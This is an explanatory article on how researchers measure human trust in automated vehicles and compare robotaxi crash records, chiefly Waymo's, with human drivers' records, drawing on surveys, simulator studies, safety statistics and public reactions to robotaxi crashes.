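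Lee and See thought people base their trust in automation on its performance (how well it does its job), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its makers built it). A robotaxi passenger might trust the car because it has braked well on every ride, because she understands that its sensors work in the dark, or because she believes the company puts safety before profit. News of a cover-up at the company could destroy her trust even if the car drove just as well as before.

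How much people rely on automation can differ from how much they trust it. Kohn and colleagues describe evidence that busy people may leave automation running because they have no attention to spare, and that people depend more on themselves when the risk is high. In earlier work by Lee and Neville Moray, operators tended to use automation when they trusted it more than their own skill, so a driver with little confidence in her own driving may rely on a system she barely trusts.

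Lee and See wanted designers to aim for appropriate reliance, meaning that people use automation where it can do the job and not where it can't. Too much trust leads to misuse, such as reading messages while a Level 2 car steers, and too little leads to disuse, such as switching off a system that drives well. Trust should match the automation's capability overall (calibration), rise and fall as that capability changes (resolution), and attach to particular functions and moments rather than to the whole car (specificity).

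*Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* surveyed drivers in late 2020 and early 2021. On a five-point scale, they trusted their cars more to keep speed and distance (an average of 4.41) than to stay centred in the lane (3.89). The survey can't show whether this difference was warranted, because nobody tested the cars.

### Hoff and Bashir's layers

In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the weather, the manoeuvre and how confident the person feels. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system. It is "initial" when based on news, reputation and friends, and "dynamic" once the person has used the system.

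A cautious passenger who has heard good reports of robotaxis might board one fairly calmly, become afraid when it turns across fast traffic, and get out trusting it more than when he got in. A single questionnaire given at the kerb would miss most of these changes.

Situational and learned trust are hard to separate because people learn from situations. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) criticise researchers for using the terms interchangeably, and prefer a simpler division between the expectations people form before using a system and the calibration of their trust as they use it. They also argue that experience should mean the range of situations someone has met, not the distance travelled, so someone who has ridden 500 kilometres on one quiet route would still be inexperienced.

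### Three questionnaires

Kohn and colleagues found 30 ways of measuring trust in automation, 16 of which rely on self-reports. Researchers most often wrote their own questions, and frequently asked only one, which makes studies hard to compare. The three published questionnaires below suit different purposes.

| Questionnaire | Format | Sample content | Scores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
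| Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) | 12 statements, rated 1 to 7 | "I am wary of the system" | Trust and distrust | Many researchers merge the two scores |
| Körber (2019) | 19 statements, rated 1 to 5 | "I can rely on the system" | Six subscales | Only two statements measure trust itself |
| Holthausen and colleagues (2020) | 6 statements, rated 1 to 7 | Whether the car reacted appropriately | One score per situation | Overlaps with rating the car's driving |

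Jian and colleagues' trust scale is the most widely used. Five of its statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are meant to express trust, such as "The system is dependable". The two sets correlated at about −0.95 in the original data, so Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all 12.

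*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested this practice on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of an AV and one of a chatbot, with one system performing well and the other badly. In the bad AV video, the car approached a crossing and did not seem to slow for a pedestrian. This time, trust and distrust correlated at only −0.70. A model that treated them as one attitude fitted poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.157. A model that treated them as two had an RMSEA of 0.103, still above the researchers' limit of 0.06, but it passed two other tests of fit.

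Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, because people with very different views can get the same combined average. Someone who knows nothing about the car and answers 4 to every statement scores 4. Someone who averages 5 on the seven trust statements and 5.4 on the five distrust statements has strong and conflicting views. Reversing the distrust answers turns 5.4 into 2.6, so this person also scores (7 × 5 + 5 × 2.6)/12 = 4.

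It remains unclear whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes. People often respond differently to negatively worded statements whatever the topic, and Walker and colleagues suggest that this alone could split the answers into two clusters. Kohn and colleagues report that the scale is also biased towards positive answers and less sensitive than some alternatives. In addition, it treats "I am familiar with the system" as a sign of trust, though a driver may distrust a system because she knows it well.

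Körber's questionnaire separates trust from the beliefs that might lead to it. The subscales cover reliability and competence, understanding and predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, a general propensity to trust, and trust itself. Researchers can use only the subscales they need. *TailCue* (2025), which tested a robotic tail as a way for AVs to communicate, used those for predictability and trust. Averaging all 19 statements would mix trust with beliefs such as perceived reliability, which the first subscale measures. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an expert-reviewed checklist, Körber reported tests of reliability and validity but no separate test of the factor structure, and added two statements after the analysis.

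The familiarity subscale of Körber's questionnaire can mislead in before-and-after studies. In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaire to people before and after two automated drives in a simulator. Average familiarity fell from 2.46 to 2.14, even though the participants had just gained experience with automated driving. They had probably changed their minds about what counted as a "similar" system.

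Using a system may change what people mean by trust. In *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024), answers about various consumer products formed two clusters before use and three afterwards. If the same happens with cars, scores from before and after use could measure different things, and the difference between them might not show how much trust changed.

Holthausen and colleagues' Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving avoids some of this by focusing on the scene a person has just experienced. For example, respondents rate whether the car reacted appropriately and whether they would have driven better themselves. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, scores on the scale averaged 4.58 for the good AV video and 1.52 for the bad one. That gap is about 2.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for Jian's trust statements.

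The comparison somewhat favors the situational scale, because the video of the failing car came from Holthausen and colleagues' own research. Some of the scale's statements are also close to measuring whether the car drove well, and few people would say it did after watching it bear down on a pedestrian. But the scale has only six statements, so researchers can repeat it after each event in a drive. For even more frequent measurements, they can use one question or have people report whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

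### What people do, and how their bodies react

Drivers who distrust a system tend to check on it. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between drivers' reported trust and how often they looked up to monitor the automation. Gaze is a useful measure of trust because it changes from second to second and can be recorded without interrupting the drive. It works best when drivers have something else to look at, since someone with nothing else to do may watch the road out of boredom.

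Interventions are harder to interpret. An editorial by Walker, Forster and colleagues (2024), also called *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, covers 15 newer studies. It describes a Wizard-of-Oz experiment by Britten and colleagues in which people rarely intervened when the car safely made an evasive manoeuvre. Walker and colleagues interpret this as a sign of high trust. They may be right, but evasive manoeuvres are so quick that some people may not have had time to react.

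People's stated trust sometimes differs sharply from their behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an experiment in which people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot. The trust they reported differed so much from their use of its help that the experimenters called the gap a "trust reliance paradox". According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, part of the difficulty is that two people can both decide to rely on a system while holding quite different attitudes towards it.

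Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, tried to separate the effects of trust, perceived risk and workload on whether drivers use automation. Sixteen people drove a simulated car through a city with roadworks and could switch its automation on or off. When the car stopped at junctions, they rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload. Jeevanandam and Jain assumed that each driver has a threshold for each of these, and uses the automation if trust or workload is above its threshold or perceived risk is below its threshold. For most participants, the decision depended on trust, perceived risk or both. Workload mattered for only one participant, probably because nobody had a second task. The time people leave automation switched on is therefore partly a measure of how dangerous the road looks to them.

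People cannot consciously control their skin conductance, which rises when the nervous system activates the sweat glands. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower readings are associated with higher trust in automation. But motion sickness and hard mental work also raise skin conductance, so a passenger who feels sick may appear to distrust the car.

van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, recorded skin conductance and faces while 32 people rode in a moving simulator. The car drove calmly or dynamically, and sometimes stopped for a pedestrian. A neural network that used skin conductance and the car's motion predicted reported perceived risk well. This does not show how much the skin readings contributed, since harsh braking is itself a good clue that someone will feel unsafe.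 Perceived risk is also not the same as trust.

Facial expression analysis revealed little. The software could analyse 24 participants, and 15 of them showed no detectable reaction to the critical event. Of the other nine, eight showed a happy expression and four showed surprise. Fear was never the main emotion. People may smile when they are nervous or relieved, and the software would record both as happiness.

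### What TRUCE-AV adds

Bhalla and colleagues' TRUCE-AV dataset combines several of these measures. Its 31 participants took two simulated drives of about 12 minutes each, with events such as an animal crossing the road and heavy rain with fog. They rated their trust from 1 to 10 on a console, ten times in the first drive and seven in the second. They also used a lever to report discomfort continuously. Sensors recorded their heart rate, and a camera tracked their gaze and facial expressions.

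Trust ratings given during the drives correlated with the trust subscale of Körber's questionnaire at 0.73 and 0.64. The quick ratings therefore measure much of what the questionnaire measures. The sample was small, though, so the true correlation for the 0.73 result could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.86. Both measures are self-reports, so the same answering habits may affect them.

A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, identified the right trust rating from heart rate, gaze and facial expression 94% of the time, compared with about 26% for simple linear models. Expression contributed most to the random forest's predictions, which is surprising given how little van Elburg and colleagues could infer from faces.

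There is reason to doubt that the 94% would hold for new passengers, because Bhalla and colleagues do not report a test on people whose data the model had never seen. Each example covered ten seconds, and a new one began every tenth of a second, so neighbouring examples shared 99% of their data. The researchers also filled in trust between the ratings by drawing straight lines. If near-copies ended up in both the training and test data, the model could score highly by memorising each drive.

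Their comfort results make this more likely. The same signals explained at most 17% of the variation in discomfort, which participants reported continuously. Yet discomfort and trust had a correlation of −0.97 in the second drive. If the two are so strongly related, heart rate and facial expression should predict both about equally well.

### How trust changes with experience

Trust usually rises over the first few uses if nothing goes wrong. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues of 15 first-time users of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The participants drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust, measured on Jian's scale, rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off by the fifth and never fell substantially.

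All 15 drivers had read the owner's manual beforehand, including the system's limits, but they gradually forgot any limits they did not encounter on the road. Drivers may therefore forget an initial warning just as they become comfortable, and be less prepared for a failure after fifty good journeys than after five.

Seeing an AV fail can greatly reduce trust. Scharowski and colleagues randomly assigned people to watch different short videos of an AV. Average trust was 4.10 out of 7 among those who saw the car drive safely and 2.06 among those who saw it apparently fail to slow for a pedestrian. But these people had no history with the car and were in no danger. Van Elburg and colleagues mention a self-driving experiment in which participants went through phases of building, losing and rebuilding trust. Participants' ratings and brain activity both changed substantially from phase to phase.

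Jeevanandam and Jain's model offers a simple way to describe a drop and recovery. It updates trust *T* every second:

*T*(*k* + 1) = *aT*(*k*) + *bd*(*k*) + *c*

Here *d* is 1 during roadworks and 0 otherwise, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers fitted to each driver. Suppose *a* = 0.9, *b* = −0.04 and *c* = 0.08. On an ordinary road, trust settles at 0.08/(1 − 0.9) = 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten seconds of roadworks reduce it to about 0.54. Ten seconds after they end, it has recovered to about 0.71. If this driver's trust threshold is 0.6, and perceived risk and workload don't affect the decision, she will switch the automation off after seven seconds of roadworks and on again three seconds after they end.

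In this model, trust always returns to the same level eventually. That may be reasonable for roadworks, which the automation in the experiment handled perfectly, but it is less plausible for a near miss. Walker and colleagues suggest that rare, unexpected events may affect trust more strongly and for longer than familiar ones. A model of real failures would need to allow trust to settle at a lower level afterwards.

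In principle, telling people about a system's limits beforehand should reduce the drop in trust after a failure. A driver who knows that the system struggles with faded lane markings learns little when the system loses track of them. But advance information does not always make people more cautious. Ayoub, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles*, cite work by Khastgir and colleagues in which introductory knowledge about the system increased trust. The 2024 editorial describes displays of a Level 2 system's limits that encouraged suitable attention and increased trust, but drivers who understood the system better did not always perform better.

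### Testing a supervising driver

Suppose two drivers each supervise the same Level 2 car through 200 hazards. The car can handle 190 of them but will fail at the other 10 unless the driver intervenes. Driver A intervenes 40 times, including at 9 of the 10 hazards the car can't handle. Driver B, who scores higher on a trust questionnaire, intervenes 6 times, including at 4 of those 10.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
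|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Needless interventions | 31 of 190 (16%) | 2 of 190 (1%) |
| Correct decisions | 168 of 200 (84%) | 192 of 200 (96%) |

B trusts the car more than A does and misses 60% of the car's failures, while A misses only 10%. Yet B makes more correct decisions, because most hazards require no intervention. B is also closer to the right number of interventions, since the car needed 10 and B made 6, while A made 40. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy or the number of interventions would conclude that B was better calibrated.

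Whether A or B does better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If a missed failure is as bad as *C* needless interventions, A's mistakes are equivalent to 31 + *C* needless interventions and B's to 2 + 6*C*, so A does better whenever *C* is more than 5.8. A is the much safer supervisor, because a missed failure could lead to a crash, while a needless intervention usually takes only a moment's effort.

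Signal detection theory helps explain what B is doing wrong. It measures how well someone distinguishes failures from other hazards as *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve. A has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, so A's *d*′ is about 2.3. B's rates are 40% and 1%, so B's *d*′ is about 2.1. They are almost equally good at recognising failures, but B waits for much stronger evidence before acting. Persuading B to step in sooner would probably help more than teaching B to spot hazards.

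Ten failures are too few for a firm conclusion. If the drivers were equally good, a difference as large as 9 against 4 would still arise by chance about 6% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Real failures are rare, so researchers usually have to stage them, and drivers who expect a staged failure may watch more closely than they would in everyday driving.

### Why a higher score can be a bad result

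A design team that aims only to raise trust scores could turn driver A into driver B. *How Much Trust is Enough* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign and recommends moderate to high trust as the general target. The paper draws on surveys about facial recognition and biometric payments, not cars. The right level of trust also depends on the vehicle, so a fixed target could be too high for a Level 2 car and too low for a good robotaxi.

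Testing a design with both good and bad driving is more informative. Suppose a friendlier voice raises average trust from 4.1 to 4.6 after a safe drive, and from 2.1 to 2.9 after a dangerous one. The gap between the two has shrunk from 2.0 points to 1.7, so people have become slightly worse at telling a safe car from a dangerous one, even though a company might call the higher trust a success.

### Testing a passenger who cannot take over

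The hazard test does not work for robotaxi passengers, because they have little to intervene with. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes that behaviour may be unobservable where there is no interaction. In van Elburg and colleagues' simulator, all 32 participants knew about a large red emergency stop button, but none of them pressed it, even though the dynamic driving style made people uncomfortable. The hazard test would count every passenger as missing every failure, whatever they thought of the car. Pressing the button would not prove good judgement either, since stopping suddenly in traffic can be dangerous.

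Walker and colleagues consider overtrust a smaller concern at Levels 4 and 5, because nobody has to take over, and think the main risk is that people will refuse to use a car that drives well. But people can still trust a robotaxi too much, for example by leaving their seat belts off or sending a small child on a ride alone.

Researchers can vary what passengers experience and check whether their trust changes accordingly. Scharowski and colleagues did this with videos, and the same approach could work with simulated rides. Real decisions, such as whether people book again at night or in the rain, are also informative. Ayoub and colleagues asked whether respondents would let children of various ages use an autonomous vehicle alone. This tests trust with more at stake, but respondents risk nothing by answering a hypothetical question. Watching passengers can help too, but someone who stares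 at a phone throughout the ride may be relaxed, bored or trying not to watch the road.

Another option is to describe a type of crossing to passengers, ask how many times out of 100 the car would handle it safely, and compare their estimates with tests of the same car. This measures perceived reliability, so researchers also need to have passengers decide whether to ride. They should also compare estimates with test results separately for each condition. Suppose passengers expect the car to handle 95 crossings out of 100 in both clear weather and fog, and it actually handles 99.9 in clear weather and 90 in fog. Their average estimate is almost exactly right, even though they underestimate the car in clear weather and overestimate it in fog.

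## Comparing perceived reliability with the driving record

Test-track trials can measure how often an AV handles a foggy crossing, but injuries are too rare to turn up in a few hundred trials. Researchers therefore have to take the injury rate in ordinary traffic from crash reports, then compare it with what the public believes.

### Making crash rates comparable

A crash rate is the number of crashes per distance driven, usually per million miles. Comparing an AV fleet with human drivers is fair only if both drove on similar roads and researchers counted their crashes the same way.

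Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, on the kinds of street its cars use. Because the rate varies so much by location, Waymo weights the human rate towards the areas where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, because the public mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages.

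Reporting differs even more. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required AV companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, the order covered almost any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. By contrast, human drivers don't tell the police about roughly 60% of crashes that only damage property, or 32% of those that injure someone.

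Police hear about only an estimated 68% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police count for human drivers by 0.68 to include unreported crashes. This correction raises the human rate across Waymo's cities from 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 82% lower than the corrected human rate and 74% lower than the uncorrected one.

Teoh and colleagues, in a study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reduced the AV figure instead. They read reports of 736 AV crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. These judgements are subjective, but they agreed fairly well with the police involvement mentioned in the reports, which was 68% for crashes judged reportable and 16% for those judged not reportable.

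Crash rates also need to be compared in the same units. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An AV fleet's rate counts its own vehicles, so it should be compared with the rate of 3.3. Compared with 1.9, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look almost 80% worse.

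*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a rate of 1.67 AV incidents per million miles, which looks close to the human crash rate, but the paper includes a caution about this comparison. The incidents come from several places and include near misses and software anomalies, while the miles come only from California.

### The 2026 figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The IIHS study covers about 50 million of those miles, from 2021 to 2024. Both figures exclude motorway miles.

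| Analysis | Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
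| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Injury, worth reporting to police | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

The two analyses find almost the same reduction in injury crashes, even though they count differently. Their results differ more for individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the IIHS figures imply 76% fewer. Waymo's human benchmark there is more than five times as high as the IIHS one (6.71 against 1.27). The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. Much of the rest probably comes from Waymo weighting its benchmark towards dense streets, since the IIHS study used the whole urban area.

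The IIHS study found that Waymo's rate for all crashes worth reporting was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that result is based on two Waymo crashes.

Neither analysis is fully independent of Waymo, because the company supplied the mileage for both. Waymo publishes its mileage, but other American operators don't. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that, as a result, nobody outside those companies can tell how often their cars crash. The good results in the table are therefore not evidence about Zoox, for example.

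Because the mileage data are missing, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. Across all operators, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front, while for human drivers the two were equally common. But the mix can't show whether an operator's cars crash too often, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

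Empty cars complicate any comparison of injuries. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's driverless crashes had nobody inside. Among the more serious crashes in Jang's data, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. Counting only driverless cars with people in them raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between the two rates. Exposing fewer people to crashes benefits the public, but it doesn't make the ride safer for a passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty, and that airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to think most of the reduction in injury crashes is real.

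Insurance claims offer another check, since people may claim for crashes that they never report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars. Compared with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

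All these benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Including them makes sense for estimating how robotaxis affect a city's road safety. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi would rather know how the robotaxi compares with professional drivers, but Waymo says there are no public data good enough to calculate this.

### Pedestrian injuries

Waymo reports that its cars were involved in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Because of chance variation, a count of 7 could plausibly come from a true average of about 3 to 14, but even 14 is far below 93. Waymo's cars were also involved in 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected, and 8 that injured a motorcyclist, compared with 43 expected.

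The IIHS study included too few crashes to confirm the pedestrian result. It found one reportable Waymo crash with a pedestrian, when human drivers would have had about four. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had one or none about 8% of the time. The study also found three crashes with cyclists, against an expected 2.5 for human drivers, and these are far too few to show whether the fleet is safer. Outside researchers could repeat the analysis on Waymo's newer data, because the company publishes the identification number of each crash report.

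None of these counts includes a pedestrian who jumped out of the way.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet causes *r* deaths per mile on average. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through *n* miles is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the fleet has to drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate *r* would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

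e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and found that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace would need about a year and a half.

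The required mileage depends on the death rate for human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the requirement to about 224 million miles. A commentator argues on their website, Driverless Future, for counting fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. That raises the original requirement from 275 million miles to 291 million.

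A single death greatly raises the mileage the fleet needs to pass the test, to about 4.74/*r* miles, or 435 million at the 2013 rate. Two deaths raise it to about 578 million. These figures use the Poisson distribution, which suits counts of rare events. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier estimates for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes.

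Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. By the 3/*r* rule, this shows only that the rate was probably below 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same cities were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and a fleet with that rate would have about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over 50 million miles. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths, and doesn't report them separately.

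Estimating a death rate precisely takes far longer than showing that it isn't high. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the 2013 death rate. Even Waymo's fleet would need almost half a century to drive that far at its 2026 pace. The software would change many times before then, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Injury crashes are a better guide for most purposes because they happen often enough to measure their rate.

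### Stalled cars and calls for help

Crash rates leave out most of the failures that passengers and other drivers see. A robotaxi that blocks a junction for ten minutes appears in Waymo's crash figures only if it is involved in a crash. The company's safety page describes how its cars can ask a remote worker for information in unusual situations, but doesn't report how often they do so or how often they get stuck.

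Many cars can also stall at once, which an average per mile would not show. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. Waymo said that the cars had asked remote staff for confirmation and that the requests had piled up. The company suspended the service that evening. A useful reliability record would therefore include the number of stalls per thousand rides, how long cars blocked the road, and how many were stuck at once.

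Some engineers want to treat the distress this causes as a safety problem. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, rate each psychological hazard by how severe the effect is, how often people are exposed to it and how hard it is to control. Ratings run from A to D, with D the worst, though some hazards are too minor to rate. Frequent stalls that left the passenger with little control would get a B if they caused only a racing heart and a D if they caused lasting anxiety. Engineers assign these ratings by judgement, so researchers still need to ask passengers how upset they were.

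### Asking people how reliable the car is

Most questions about perceived safety are about feelings. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, drivers gave an average rating of 4.22 out of 5 to "I feel safe most of the time" and 3.86 to a statement about entrusting a close relative's safety to the car. People may be more willing to accept a risk for themselves than for someone they love, so the choice of question can change how safe a car appears. Perceived safety was also strongly related to trust (path coefficient 0.69), although earlier studies have modelled the influence in both directions.

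Researchers can't compare an average rating of 4.22 with a crash rate, so they need to ask respondents for a number, as they would with foggy crossings. They could ask, "Over a certain distance, human drivers in this city are involved in 100 crashes that injure someone. How many would robotaxis be involved in over the same distance?" Based on Waymo's own figures, the answer is about 18 for its cities as a whole. A respondent who says 150 is mistaken about the record, while one who says 20 and still refuses to ride has some other objection, which better crash statistics won't remove.

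Surveys need a separate question about stalls, such as how many rides out of 1,000 would end with the car stuck. Someone could reasonably believe that robotaxis seldom hurt anyone but often stall and block traffic.

### Why beliefs differ from the record

Passengers get almost no evidence about a robotaxi's crash rate from their own rides. Someone who takes 100 rides of five miles each has about a 0.03% chance of being in an injury crash at Waymo's rate, and about a 0.19% chance at the rate for human drivers. But if one ride in 200 ended in a stall, about 39% of these passengers would experience at least one. They will judge the car's reliability largely by stalls, hesitations and wrong turns, which may have little to do with its crash rate.

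People learn about crashes mainly from the news, which seldom mentions how many miles the cars drove. In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless crashes worth reporting rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but its rate fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, because the miles driven grew faster than the crashes. Anyone following the headlines could easily have concluded that the cars were getting worse. Park and colleagues reproduce a chart from an earlier review in which public fear of AVs rises and falls with the number of reported accidents. If fear does follow that number, a growing fleet could frighten more people even while it becomes safer.

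People may also judge the cars against an inflated view of their own driving, since most drivers think they are better than average. A woman who believes she has a third as many crashes as the average driver will think a robotaxi with 68% fewer crashes than average is about as safe as she is. She might be right, since the average includes drunk drivers and she may never drink. But most drivers can't be far better than most other drivers, and her own record is irrelevant if she would otherwise take a taxi.

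### How safe people want the cars to be

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reported three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants in total. They concluded that people would be reluctant to adopt AVs unless the cars met extremely high and perhaps unrealistic safety standards. They attributed this partly to two tendencies that proved hard to overcome: people's belief that they drive better than average, and algorithm aversion, which is preferring human judgement to a machine's even when the machine performs better.

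In 2019, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu found a lower safety requirement. They asked 499 people to judge different levels of traffic risk, with one group considering self-driving vehicles and the other human-driven ones, and compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group would accept. To be tolerable, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. But half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk. Much of the disagreement about how safe is safe enough may therefore arise because some researchers ask what risk people would tolerate and others ask what risk they would like.

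Waymo arguably already meets the lower standard for injury crashes. The human rate is 5.6 times Waymo's according to the company's figures and 5.3 times according to the IIHS study. Nobody can yet say the same about deaths, and no fleet has shown a hundredfold improvement.

In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, chief executive Jonathan Adkins complained that people expect AVs to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive quotes him warning against overreacting to a single viral video. He is right that one video is poor evidence of how often a problem occurs. But it can be good evidence of a fault that thousands of other cars may share because they run the same software, whereas we can infer much less about other drivers from one drunk driver's crash.

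### Crashes and how companies disclose them

In March 2018 an Uber test car with a human operator on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In late 2017, 63% of American drivers had told AAA that they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. By May 2018 the share was 73%, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). Among millennials it rose from 49% to 64%. But a Tesla driver also died in a widely reported crash that March, so we can't tell from the polls how much of the rise was due to the Uber crash. AAA put the share of all drivers at 55% by 2022, so the rise didn't last if the later polls are comparable.

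In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet, according to *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*. The crash ended Cruise's robotaxi service. A human driver might also have hit her, but an attentive one would probably not have driven on with a person under the car.

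Cruise's reporting of the crash to the authorities was a separate failure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise initially showed it video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from its crash reports. When a company hides details of one crash, it casts doubt on all its other reports, which regulators rely on to judge whether its cars are safe.

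National polls barely changed in response, and AAA's next survey found slightly fewer drivers afraid than the one before the crash. Cruise lost its permits, and eventually its business, without a measurable rise in public fear, which suggests that losing a regulator's confidence can do more damage than losing a few points in a poll.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Teoh and colleagues report that the nine-year-old had minor injuries and that the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Within days, Waymo published its own account, which said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting the child. Waymo used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo disclosed these details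 much sooner than Cruise did in its case, but the comparison with a human driver needs outside checking because Waymo chose the model. The comparison also assumes that the human would have been driving at the same speed, when a careful driver passing a school at drop-off time might already have slowed down.

Public anger doesn't always depend on how badly people are hurt. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, protests followed incidents in which Waymo cars hit animals, including a small dog in San Francisco. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, called for residents to vote on whether AVs could operate there. An injury rate that counts only people would omit these incidents.

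Researchers could separate reactions to a crash from reactions to its disclosure with an experiment. All participants would read about the same crash, but a randomly chosen half would learn that the company reported it fully, and the other half that it left something out. Adding versions with a minor and a serious injury would show whether the harm or the concealment matters more to people.

### Who gets the blame

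After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the test operator but not Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having limited control over it.

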